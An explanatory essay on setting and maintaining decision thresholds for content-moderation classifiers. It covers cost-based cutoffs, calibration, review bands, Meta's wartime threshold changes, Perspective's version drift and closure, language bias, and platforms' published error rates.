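Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule in a more general form that also allows correct decisions to have costs.

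If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is a probability of 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. In the invented stream, 12% of the comments scored 0.4–0.6 are harmful and 30% of those scored 0.6–0.8, so the platform should flag comments with a raw score of 0.6 or more. Platt scaling gives the same answer because it converts a raw score of 0.6 to a probability of 0.20.

| Raw threshold | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
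|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16,500 | 400 | 18,100 |
| 0.4 | 6,900 | 800 | 10,100 |
| 0.6 | 2,500 | 1,400 | 8,100 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 2,300 | 9,600 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 3,900 | 15,600 |

A platform that reads the raw scores as probabilities will set its threshold at 0.2 and incur a loss of 18,100 units instead of 8,100. That is more than the 15,600 units it would lose with the classifier switched off.

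The platform needs only a rough estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Of the thresholds in the table, 0.6 is the best whenever a miss is between 2.3 and 7.3 times as bad as a false alarm. If moderators can agree that the ratio is between three and seven, they can choose 0.6 without settling on an exact figure.

A platform can also find the threshold with the lowest total cost without recalibrating. Elkan recommends this for classifiers that rank items correctly but give probabilities that are too extreme. The platform labels comments from every band, applies the sampling weights and adds up the costs at each threshold, as in the table. Calibrated probabilities are more convenient if the costs change often or differ between comments, because the platform can calculate a new cutoff directly.

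Many programs use a default cutoff of 0.5, which is right only if the two errors are equally bad. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide for users of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that this default is most likely not optimal. In its example, a bank loses five times as much by accepting a bad borrower as by rejecting a good one. By the formula above, the bank should reject anyone with more than a 17% chance of being a bad borrower.

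Elkan points out that a common mistake in setting the costs is measuring them from different starting points. A platform might, for example, count the staff time spent on a removal only when the removal was wrong. Suppose every removal takes 1 unit of staff time, a wrongful one does 1 unit of further damage, and a miss still costs 4. Staff time counts against correct removals too, so the right cutoff is 2 / (2 + 4 − 1), or 0.4. Counting it only for wrongful removals would give 2 / (2 + 4), or 0.33.

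An error can also be worse on one item than on another. Elkan's example is a credit card company, which loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent payment and should therefore be more suspicious of large payments. Similarly, a platform should be more suspicious of a possible threat that a million people are about to see. If missing it would be 40 times as bad as a false alarm, the platform should act once the probability reaches 1/41, or 2.4%.

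### Limits on precision, false alarms and reviews

Many platforms can't quantify the cost of a mistake but can say how many mistakes they will tolerate. If the invented platform requires at least 80% of its flags to be correct, it has to set the threshold at 0.8. It then flags 2,000 comments and finds 41% of all harmful comments. With the costs used above, the total cost is 1,500 units higher than at a threshold of 0.6.

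A precision floor applies to the average across all flagged comments, so a threshold can meet it even when many of those comments are probably harmless. With a floor of 50%, the platform could lower its threshold to 0.6, where exactly half of the 5,000 flagged comments are harmful. But 3,000 of them score between 0.6 and 0.8, and only 30% of those are harmful. To remove only comments that are more likely harmful than not, the platform needs a probability cutoff of 0.5, which again puts the score threshold at 0.8.

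A false-alarm budget limits the share of harmless comments that the classifier flags. A budget of 1% allows the platform 961 false alarms. The platform would have 2,500 at a threshold of 0.6 and 400 at 0.8, so it has to choose 0.8. The budget is easy to maintain because the false-alarm rate stays the same when the amount of harm changes, as long as the harmless comments stay similar. But a small budget doesn't guarantee good precision. If only one comment in 1,000 were harmful, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 comments. There would be at most 100 correct flags, so precision could not exceed about 9%.

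ClueBot NG, a program that reverts vandalism on Wikipedia without human approval, operates under a limit on its false-alarm rate. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot catches about 40% of vandalism with a maximum false-alarm rate of 0.1%. An earlier limit of 0.25% caught about 55%. The operators did not choose the threshold with the best overall accuracy, which would classify over 90% of edits correctly.

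The change from 0.25% to 0.1% suggests how the operators weigh the two errors. If one edit in 20 were vandalism, 100,000 edits would include 5,000 acts of vandalism and 95,000 good edits. The stricter setting would miss 750 more acts of vandalism and spare about 140 good edits. The change is worthwhile only if reverting a good edit is at least five times as bad as missing an act of vandalism. That ratio seems reasonable for Wikipedia, where human editors can still revert what the bot misses.

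A strict limit on false alarms is useful only if the classifier gives its highest scores to few harmless items. Suppose a guard model gives a score of exactly 1 to 80% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, and 0 to the rest. No threshold produces a false-alarm rate of 1%. The platform could flag a random fifth of the answers scored 1, but its recall would fall from 80% to 16%.

Na found this problem in a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict on text and images. The answer is usually settled by the time the model reaches its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. When false alarms were limited to 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. ResponseGuard, Na's own model, scores items without writing any reasoning, and its scores were much better spread. Its expected calibration error was 4.3%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.5%. Na tested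 only one reasoning guard, but anyone who plans to run such a guard with a strict limit on false alarms should first check how its scores are distributed.

The false-alarm budget also has to be set for the unit that users experience, which here is a whole answer. With a threshold of 0.5, ResponseGuard's sentence-by-sentence checks interrupted 95% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Even a low false-alarm rate per check can add up to a high rate per answer. If each check had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless answer of 20 sentences would have an 18% chance of being cut off.

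Review capacity is the simplest limit on the threshold. If the invented platform's moderators can read 5,000 comments, they read the 5,000 with the highest scores, which puts the threshold at 0.6. This works with uncalibrated scores, but the threshold then depends on staffing and traffic instead of harm. If traffic doubled and the mix of comments stayed the same, the moderators would have to skip half of the comments scoring above 0.6.

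### Why the best F1 depends on the test set

Researchers often choose the threshold with the highest F1 because it requires no decision about costs. But F1 contains an implicit cost ratio. It can be written as

F1 = 2 × harmful comments flagged / (all comments flagged + all harmful comments)

F1 is twice the number of harmful comments flagged, divided by the number of comments flagged plus the number that are harmful. Flagging one more comment with probability p of harm adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1, so the cutoff that maximizes F1 is half of the highest F1. In the invented stream the highest F1 is 0.56, which gives a cutoff of 0.28, as if a miss were 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm. A better classifier would have a higher F1 and therefore a higher cutoff, even if each mistake did the same harm as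 before.

The result also depends heavily on the base rate. The following table compares the invented stream with the earlier test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless comments.

| Threshold | F1 on the half-harmful set | F1 on the stream | Precision on the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flag everything) | 0.67 | 0.08 | 3.9% |
| 0.2 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 17.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 31% |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 50% |
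| 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 80% |

A developer who tunes F1 on the half-harmful set will choose a threshold of 0.2 and report an F1 of 0.87. On the stream, that threshold has a precision of 17.5%. False alarms look rare on the half-harmful set because it contains one harmless comment for every harmful one, while the stream contains about 25. Tuning on the half-harmful set has the same effect on the stream as weighting a miss 32 times as heavily as a false alarm. Applying sampling weights before calculating F1 corrects the error.

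In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well guard models adapt to stricter and looser platforms. They collected 2,000 prompts and 2,000 chatbot answers, half of them benign and the rest divided equally between four levels of severity. The strict policy allowed only benign content, the moderate policy also allowed low-severity content, and the loose policy treated only the two most severe levels as unsafe. For each guard and policy, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 on separate validation items.

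Under the strict policy, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 66.67% on both prompts and answers, and WildGuard had the same F1 on answers. A classifier that flags every item gets exactly this score when half the items are harmful. WildGuard's 54.55% on answers under the moderate policy is also the score for flagging everything, since 37.5% of those items are unsafe. The tuned thresholds therefore probably flagged everything or nearly everything, which would make them useless on a platform where most content is harmless.

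The changing base rate also makes it harder to compare F1 across policies. The share of unsafe items fell from 50% under the strict policy to 25% under the loose one. That change alone would lower F1 from 83% to 69% for a guard with a recall of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 20% under both policies. Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell by a similar amount, from 83% to 67%, which Ding and colleagues take as evidence that such guards are brittle. Comparing guards under the same policies is more informative. FlexGuard, which Ding and colleagues trained to work under policies of different strictness, fell only from 84% to 78%.

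FlexGuard gives each item a severity score from 0 to 100, and a platform can set the threshold at 20 for a strict policy, 40 for a moderate one and 60 for a loose one. These thresholds come from the written definitions of the severity levels, so they require no labels from the platform. They worked nearly as well as thresholds tuned for each policy, with an average F1 of 80.3% compared with 81.8% on prompts, and 78.7% against 80.3% on answers.

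A FlexGuard score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of harm. Moving the threshold from 40 to 60 changes which content counts as a violation. The cost rule keeps that definition fixed and sets how sure the platform has to be before it removes an item. A platform that wants to remove only severe content and avoid wrongful removals has to make both decisions. It could label items under its own policy and estimate the probability of a violation at each FlexGuard score.

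F1 can improve when a classifier gets worse. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested Laya, a model that reads instructions like a chatbot but returns only a choice or a number. Showing Laya five similar posts with their correct labels lowered its AUC on one collection of offensive posts from 0.60 to 0.52 and its accuracy from 56% to 43%. Its F1 rose from 57% to 59% because it flagged many more posts.

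### Flagging as many items as are harmful

Researchers who measure harm sometimes set the threshold so that the share of flagged items equals the known base rate. In the invented stream, this means flagging the 3,900 comments with the highest scores. Every false alarm then takes the place of a harmful comment, so there are as many misses as false alarms, and precision equals recall. If harm is spread evenly within the 0.6–0.8 band, the platform makes about 1,730 mistakes of each kind, and precision and recall are both 56%.

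Setting the threshold so that a classifier flags the same share of items as human raters did prevents it from greatly overstating the amount of harm. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, studied 1.25 million news comments, of which human raters had labelled 7.6% toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small language model from Anthropic, labelled 22% of them toxic. The larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested on a 5% sample of the comments, labelled 27% of that sample toxic. Flagging only the 7.6% of comments that a model rates most toxic would bring its total into line with the human raters'.

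But the total is then correct by design, so it provides no new information. The rule is useful for comparisons, for example between topics or months, but these can still be wrong. Yue and Vance asked whether comments become more toxic deeper in a reply thread. In the 5% sample, the human labels showed toxicity falling by 0.16 percentage points with each level of replies, while Haiku's verdicts showed it rising by about 1.03 points. When the researchers asked Haiku for ratings from 0 to 100 and flagged only as many comments as the human raters had, toxicity still appeared to rise, by about 0.23 points per level.

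This happened mainly because Haiku tended to mistake the word "you" for a sign of hostility, and deeper replies use it more often. Yue and Vance tested seven language models at the human flag rate, and each flagged harmless comments with four or more uses of words such as "you" and "your" at least 3.3 times as often as harmless comments with none. Moving the threshold changes how many of these mistakes a model makes, but not which kinds of comment it misjudges.

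### Human review between two thresholds

A platform with moderators can use two thresholds. It automatically removes comments that score above the upper one, leaves up those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a moderator.

The cost rule extends easily to this case. Let c be the cost of a review, and assume that reviewers are always right. Review is cheaper than leaving a comment up when c < p × C_FN, and cheaper than removing it automatically when c < (1 − p) × C_FP. The platform should therefore review comments with

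c / C_FN < p < 1 − c / C_FP

If a false alarm costs 1 unit, a miss 4 and a review 0.4, a comment is worth reviewing when its probability of being harmful is between 0.1 and 0.6. In the invented stream, the platform should therefore review the 8,000 comments in the two score bands between 0.4 and 0.8, where 12% and 30% of comments are harmful. The reviews cost 3,200 units, the 400 false alarms above 0.8 cost 400, and the 800 misses below 0.4 cost 3,200. The total is 6,800, compared with 8,100 for the best single threshold. If a review cost more than 0.8 units, no comment would be worth reviewing.

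On Wikipedia, ClueBot NG reverts edits on its own, so it needs a very low false-alarm rate. A different model scores edits for human patrollers by how likely they are to be damaging. The threshold for these scores can be low because a person makes the final decision. In an example from Wikimedia's *More better model information and threshold optimizations*, checking every edit that scores above 0.148 should catch 91% of the damaging ones and let patrollers skip about three-quarters of all edits.

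A review band only works if the classifier is more often right outside it. Na's ResponseGuard was wrong on 17.2% of its test items overall, but on only 5.5% of the half about which it was most confident. Mazzoni and Failla looked at decisions in which a model's stated confidence was at least 0.8:

| Model and task | Accuracy on all items | Share with confidence of at least 0.8 | Accuracy on that share |
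|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Bluesky posts | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| Jev, Reddit community rules | 53.6% | 41.0% | 67.6% |
| Laya, Bluesky posts | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |

A platform could let Jev decide the Bluesky posts it is confident about and send the other 28% to moderators, since Jev was right about only two-thirds of those. The same confidence threshold would be a poor choice for the Reddit rules, where almost a third of the confident decisions were wrong. Laya was slightly less accurate when confident than overall, so its confidence is no basis for choosing which of those posts moderators should review.

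### Which comments to review first

Moderators usually can't read every comment in the review band, so the platform has to choose which ones they read first. In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) compared starting with the highest toxicity scores and starting with the scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain. They trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussions and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on news comments. They simulated moderators who corrected between 0.1% and 20% of the comments and never made a mistake, while the classifier decided the rest.

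Starting with uncertain comments gave the combined system a higher AUC at every level of review, and on the Wikipedia comments the review order made more difference than the choice of classifier. When Kivlichan and colleagues instead counted how many reviewed comments the classifier would have got wrong, starting with the highest scores became better once moderators could review a large share of the comments. That share was smaller for the news comments, where toxicity was rarer. The likely reason is that the classifiers made more false alarms than misses, so a long list of high-scoring comments contained many of their mistakes.

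Kivlichan and colleagues' simulation assumes that the classifier can remove comments by itself. For platforms where only a moderator can remove comments, they suggest reviewing a mixture of uncertain and high-scoring ones. The invented stream shows how much this assumption matters. Suppose moderators can review 5,000 comments at no extra cost, and a miss is again four times as bad as a false alarm.

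| Comments reviewed | Cost if the classifier can also remove comments | Cost if only moderators can |
|---|---|---|
| The 5,000 with the highest scores | 5,600 | 5,600 |
| The 5,000 with raw scores of 0.4–0.6 | 5,700 | 13,200 |
| The 3,000 scored 0.6–0.8 and 2,000 of those scored 0.4–0.6 | 5,040 | 11,040 |

The last row shows the best choice of comments to review when the classifier can act alone. It starts with the comments for which review saves the most on average. The average saving is the smaller of p × C_FN and (1 − p) × C_FP. Reviewing a comment with a 30% chance of harm saves 0.7 units on average, compared with 0.48 for a 12% chance and 0.2 for an 80% chance. Choosing comments with raw scores near 0.5 works less well because these scores overstate the chance of harm.

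If only moderators can remove comments, obvious abuse stays online while they review uncertain cases. They should therefore start with the highest-scoring comments, where they will find the most harm per review.

### Thresholds in comment software and at Meta

The default threshold of 0.8 in Coral's commenting software looks cautious. The software's Perspective plugin warns users and rejects comments that exceed the threshold, according to the Coral Project's instructions. The project's product guide gives the default as "0.8 or 80%" and describes Perspective as guessing the probability that a comment is abusive or toxic. If the scores were calibrated, rejecting comments only above 0.8 would mean treating a false alarm as four times as bad as a miss.

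In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, however, people rated only 37% of the comments with Perspective scores between 0.8 and 0.9 as toxic. If a newsroom with similar comments and readers rejected everything in this range, it was treating a miss as at least 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps without its editors intending to.

After the Hamas attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the confidence thresholds at which its classifiers removed content for hate speech, incitement or harassment. The change covered content from Israel and Gaza in all languages, according to *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel*, a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation. Meta told the Board that it was putting safety first. The lower thresholds reduced the risk of missing violations, including where there were too few human reviewers, but made wrongful removals more likely. Meta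 described the change as temporary and had not reversed it by 11 December.

According to Wall Street Journal figures quoted in a letter from Senator Warren's office to Meta's chief executive, Meta normally hid a comment as hateful only if its system was 80% certain of a violation. It lowered the threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East and then to 25% for the Palestinian territories. If these percentages were calibrated probabilities, Meta would have been treating a miss as 0.25, 1.5 and 3 times as bad as a false alarm at the three thresholds. The weight of a miss relative to a false alarm would have risen sixfold across much of the Middle East and twelvefold in the Palestinian territories.

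Meta's reason for the difference was that hateful comments kept appearing after the first change, especially from the Palestinian territories, according to a Meta manager cited in the Journal's story, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments* (2023). Muslim employees objected on an internal forum that the company had promised to apply its rules equally everywhere. Senator Warren made a similar complaint in her letter.

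A lower score threshold can be consistent with the same standard if harm has become more common. By the base-rate correction, a comment scored 0.25 has an 80% chance of being harmful if the base-rate odds are twelve times what they were when the scores were calibrated, as they would be if the share of hateful comments rose from 1% to about 11%. If the share rose by less than that, Meta would have been hiding Palestinian comments on weaker evidence than it required elsewhere.

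The calculation also assumes that the classifier works equally well in every dialect. The Journal reported that Meta's tools had struggled with Palestinian Arabic and sometimes lacked enough data in Hebrew. *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* reports that an independent analysis in 2022 had already found signs that Meta enforced its rules too strictly on Arabic content compared with Hebrew. Part of the reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew, so setting the same threshold for everyone would not have produced equal treatment.

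### Who bears each error

The cost rule adds up mistakes as if they all affected the same person. In practice, misses harm the targets and readers of abuse, while false alarms harm people who post harmless content. A threshold that minimises the total can still put most of the burden on one group.

Those who favour a low threshold in a crisis can argue that threats spread faster than moderators can read them, and that a platform can restore a comment later but cannot undo the harm from a threat. But a post about a war may matter most on the day it appears, so restoring it weeks later repairs little of the damage. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that Meta had wrongly removed peaceful expression in support of Palestine, and named overreliance on automated tools as one of the causes.

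The two sides can partly avoid the conflict by making false alarms less harmful. Meta normally gives users a "strike" for a violation, and several strikes can lead to a suspended account. During the war it withheld strikes when it automatically removed videos that matched ones it had already banned. The Oversight Board accepted that withholding strikes can make a strict rule more proportionate, but it still overturned the removal of the video in that case.

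A milder action also justifies a lower threshold. If putting a warning on a harmless comment does a fifth as much damage as removing it, and a warning on a harmful comment prevents all its harm, the cutoff in the invented example falls from 0.2 to 0.2 / 4.2, or about 0.048. The platform could then put warnings on comments with raw scores of 0.4 or more. If readers often click through the warning, it prevents less harm and the cutoff should be higher. A platform that warns, removes and suspends therefore needs a separate threshold for each action.

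## Keeping a threshold valid when the classifier or the content changes

A platform chooses its threshold for one classifier and one stream of content. If the developer updates the model, harm becomes more common, or people start posting in a new language or slang, the same threshold will produce different numbers of false alarms and misses. The platform can detect some of these changes by labelling the comments it flags, but it can detect the others only if it also labels comments it didn't flag.

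### Signs that something has changed

The table shows how five changes would affect the invented platform at a threshold of 0.6. The stream stays at 100,000 comments, so in the last two rows the new comments replace harmless ones with low scores.

| Change | Share flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 50% | 64% |
| A new model version, whose scores are the squares of the old ones | 2.4% | 72% | 44% |
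| Harm becomes twice as common | 7.4% | 68% | 64% |
| Harm becomes half as common | 3.8% | 33% | 64% |
| 2,000 harmless comments in a language that the classifier wrongly scores above 0.6 | 7.0% | 36% | 64% |
| 1,000 harmful comments in new slang that scores below 0.2 | 5.0% | 50% | 51% |

The share of comments flagged is easy to monitor, but a change in it can have more than one cause. It rises both when harm doubles and when the classifier misclassifies comments in a new language. Labelling 200 random flagged comments would distinguish the two cases, because precision rises to 68% when harm doubles and falls to 36% when the new language is the cause.

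Precision can also be misleading, because it can rise while the platform finds less of the harm. After the model update in the table, 72% of flags are correct instead of 50%, but the platform now finds only 44% of the harm. Lowering the threshold to 0.36 would restore the old results.

The new slang changes neither the share flagged nor the precision. It shows up only in the bottom band, where the harmful share rises from 0.5% to 1.75%. A sample of 100 comments from that band would have a 17% chance of containing no harmful comments, while a sample of 1,000 would contain about 17 instead of 5. Longer comments can cause the same problem. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, an undocumented limit. A site that began to allow longer comments would have missed any abuse beyond the limit.

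A change in the base rate can make a threshold wrong even though recall stays the same. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, items should be flagged when their chance of being harmful is above 20%, whatever the base rate. Suppose this puts the score threshold at 0.6. If harmful content becomes twice as common, the harmful share in the 0.4–0.6 band rises from 12% to 22%, so the threshold should fall to 0.4. If it becomes half as common, the harmful share in the 0.6–0.8 band falls from 30% to 17%, so the threshold should rise to 0.8.

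A new calibration plot helps show which correction the platform needs. If the odds of harm have changed by about the same factor at every score, the base-rate formula is enough. If the curve has moved only at some scores, or only for comments in one language, the platform should refit the scores to new labels.

A platform can check whether the classifier has changed by rescoring the same few hundred texts every week, which requires no labels. If the scores differ, the cause must be the classifier and not the incoming content.

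### When a provider updates the model

Jigsaw retrained Perspective without letting users choose a version, and warned that it could not announce every update. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a test that Gehman and colleagues published with Perspective scores in 2020.

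When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the roughly 100,000 prompts in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a 49% fall, but these counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The texts were the same, so the drop in the share flagged, from 22% to 12%, came entirely from the classifier.

The update also changed the order of language models in HELM, a public benchmark that adds new models over time. HELM kept the old scores of earlier models, so its ranking compared results from different versions of Perspective. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored texts from all 37 models in April 2023, the share of toxic texts changed for 13 models and the rank changed for 24, though the least toxic models hardly moved. Ranked from least to most toxic, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd because its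 share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. This small drop moved it twelve places because the models ranked 23rd to 34th all had shares between 9.0% and 10.1%.

A similar problem arises when researchers compare a new method for making language models less toxic with published figures for older methods. If the classifier has become more lenient in the meantime, the new method will look better even if it has no effect. Rescoring UDDIA, a method published only months earlier, lowered its average highest score per prompt from 33.2% to 23.6%. Once all the methods had scores from the same classifier version, UDDIA compared less well with the others than before.

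The study had no new human labels, so it cannot show which version was more accurate, and the later one may well have been better. But anyone who kept a threshold of 0.5 was applying a different standard without knowing it. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their texts with the date of scoring. They advise benchmark operators to rescore a control set whenever they add a model, and to rescore everything if the control scores have changed.

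### The same threshold in another language

A site that expands into a new language may need a different threshold there, even if its users behave in the same way. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Bias*, found that Perspective gave German texts higher scores than texts in other languages. They compared three collections:

| Texts | Median score in German | Median score in the comparison texts |
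|---|---|---|
| 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries | 0.075 (German-speaking countries) | 0.023 (other countries) |
| 2.7 million tweets about Covid-19 vaccines | 0.132 | 0.026 (Italian) |
| Summaries of about 12,000 Wikipedia pages | Higher than in English | Not reported |

The German tweets probably scored higher because of how the classifier treats German, rather than because German speakers write ruder tweets. When Nogara and colleagues machine-translated the German vaccine tweets into English, the median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Machine translation probably didn't cause the drop by softening insults, because translating Italian tweets into English barely changed their median score. Italian tweets also scored higher when translated into German than when translated into English. The Wikipedia result also supports this explanation, since encyclopedia articles contain few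 insults in any language.

These medians are far below any normal threshold, so the effect on moderation depends on the highest scores. In a sample of 10,000 vaccine tweets, a threshold of 0.7 would have removed about ten times more tweets in German than in English translation. Nogara and colleagues did not have people label the tweets, so the study can't show how many of the extra removals would have been wrong or what the German threshold should have been.

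A platform could fit a separate calibration curve to German labels, but recalibration cannot separate comments with the same score. More than 10% of the tweets from German-speaking countries had one of just ten exact scores, which suggests a fault in the model.

Scores that are too low are harder to notice than scores that are too high. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A site that used one threshold for all languages would see its German false alarms among the flagged comments, but it would find the missed Hindi insults only by labelling low-scoring Hindi comments.

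### Moving a threshold from Perspective to a replacement

Every site that uses Perspective has to replace it by the end of 2026, and Jigsaw is not offering help with the move. The easiest course is to copy the old threshold into the new software. Suppose the invented platform's classifier closes, and a replacement gives the same 100,000 comments these scores:

| Replacement's score | Comments | Harmful | Share harmful |
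|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 90,000 | 500 | 0.6% |
| 0.2–0.4 | 2,000 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.4–0.6 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 2,000 | 300 | 15% |
| 0.8–1 | 5,000 | 2,900 | 58% |

The replacement is the better classifier, since its 5,000 highest-scoring comments include 2,900 harmful ones instead of 2,500. But if the platform keeps its threshold of 0.6, it will flag 7,000 comments, and moderators who can read 5,000 will fall behind. With a miss four times as bad as a false alarm, the total cost is 6,600 units at 0.6 and 6,100 at 0.8. A score of 0.6 from the old classifier and a score of 0.6 from the new one mean different things, so the platform has to find the new threshold from data:

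1. While the old classifier still works, score a few weeks of comments with both, and save the texts, the scores and the date.
2. As a temporary threshold, use the new score that flags the same share of comments as before. In the example this is 0.8.
3. Have people label random comments from every band of the new scores, and record the sampling weights.
4. Fit Platt scaling or isotonic regression to the weighted labels, and choose the threshold again from the costs or limits that matter to the platform.
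5. Run the replacement for a while without letting it act, and have reviewers check what it would have done.

Meta runs a trial like the one in step 5 before it launches new moderation technology, according to its *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). Reviewers check the logged decisions on current content, because a system that did well on its training data may do worse on what people are posting now.

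A platform that misses the closing date can still carry out steps 3 to 5, but it can no longer compare the two classifiers on new comments. It can reuse the labels it collected for the old classifier if it kept the texts and sampling weights and the content has not changed much. To do so, it scores those texts with the replacement and fits a new curve to the scores and labels.

If the platform has scores from both the old and new classifiers, it can compare them with few labels by labelling only comments that one flags and the other doesn't. Suppose each flags 5,000 comments and 3,500 of these are the same. That leaves 1,500 comments that only the old one flags and 1,500 that only the new one flags. If 500 of the first group and 900 of the second are harmful, the new classifier finds 400 more harmful comments for the same amount of review. Labelling about 150 comments from each group would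 be enough to show that the new classifier is better. The platform could not estimate its recall from these labels, because neither group includes the harmful comments that both classifiers miss.

The choice of replacement also affects how often the platform must repeat this work. A downloaded model such as Detoxify changes only when the platform installs a new version, but it doesn't learn new slurs. Detoxify covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen, and its developers warn that it tends to score swearing as toxic whatever the writer's tone or intent. Hartmann and colleagues recommend models with open weights and clear version numbers, but found no existing classifier with both a citable version and a clear statement of what it measures.

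### What the closure means for published research

Researchers who used Perspective can't repeat their measurements once it closes. Hartmann and colleagues searched three databases for papers about Perspective, found 768 records and checked the full text of 397. With 12 more papers that they found through citations, they counted 241 that used or studied the service:

| Use of Perspective | Papers |
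|---|---|
| As a classifier to compare with others | 83 |
| To evaluate language models | 61 |
| To measure online discussion | 50 |
| To filter training data | 29 |
| As the subject of a critique | 18 |

The first author sorted the papers by hand, and a language model used as a check agreed on the type of use for 80% of them, so the counts are approximate. In 140 of the papers, Perspective was used to measure something or to select training data. Some developers used it for both. If Perspective wrongly scored a dialect as toxic, filtering would remove text in that dialect from the training data, and the resulting model would then be rated less toxic because it didn't write in the dialect.

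To preserve some basis for comparison, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They collected the scores between May and August 2026 and recorded the time of each request because Perspective had no visible version number. The release contains identifiers instead of the texts, so users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some social media posts may no longer be available.

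Anyone who has the texts can score them with a new classifier and see which of its scores correspond to a Perspective score of 0.8. This helps compare new results with recent ones, but it cannot recover the version of Perspective used in a 2020 paper. It is also a poor way to set a platform's threshold, because many of the datasets contain far more abuse than a platform's ordinary content.

### Error rates in platforms' reports

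The error rates that large platforms must publish under the EU's Digital Services Act could let outsiders notice when a classifier gets worse. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) includes a template for reporting accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". This wording is confusing because recall also depends on the harmful content that the classifier missed, which is still online.

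The first reports to use the template cover the second half of 2025. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the figures for eight platforms. The three measures together imply what share of the tested items broke the rules:

share violating = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

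The formula divides the share of items with a wrong decision by the number of misses and false alarms per violating item.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share violating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | Impossible (over 100%) |
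| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

The implied shares are approximate because the platforms rounded their figures, but they differ far too much for the recall column to be a fair comparison. Snapchat's three figures can't all describe the same set of items. YouTube would have about the same accuracy, 98.9%, if it removed nothing.

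TikTok's figures suggest that a platform can report a high recall by leaving out the violations it never found. Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* reports TikTok's statement that automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review. TikTok's recall is the same number, so TikTok seems to have divided the violations its automated systems handled by all the violations it found. If the invented platform's classifier removed 2,500 harmful comments and moderators found another 100, this method would give a recall of 96%, even though 1,300 more were still online and the true recall was 64%.

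The template also requires figures for each official EU language, which might reveal problems like the one Perspective had with German. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven and Pinterest covered none, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead.

Before the template, Meta reported an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed. For the first half of 2025, the rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. For ordinary posts on Facebook, it ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, with 10.7% in English and 18.5% in German. The combined rate is probably lower because it includes the roughly 100 million accounts that Facebook closed automatically. Meta warns that some restored content had been removed correctly and that some errors are never reversed.

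Overturn rates depend on who appeals as well as on how many removals are wrong. These Facebook figures for the EU include removals by people:

| Policy | Removed | Appeals | Restored after appeal | Restored, as share of removals | Restored, as share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 2.5% | 12% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 7.6% | 55% |

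Some appeals concern removals from earlier periods. If everyone whose post was wrongly removed appealed and won, the error rate for hateful conduct would be about 2.5%. If the removals that weren't appealed were wrong as often as those that were, it would be about 12%. The true figure could lie between these or outside them, since reviewers can decide appeals wrongly. A rise in the overturn rate may mean that the classifier has got worse, or only that Meta has made it easier to appeal.

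An overturn rate for removals also leaves out misses. In the same six months, people filed 1.9 million complaints about posts that Facebook had left up after a report, and Facebook then removed 190,252 of those posts. That count includes only misses that somebody reported and then complained about.

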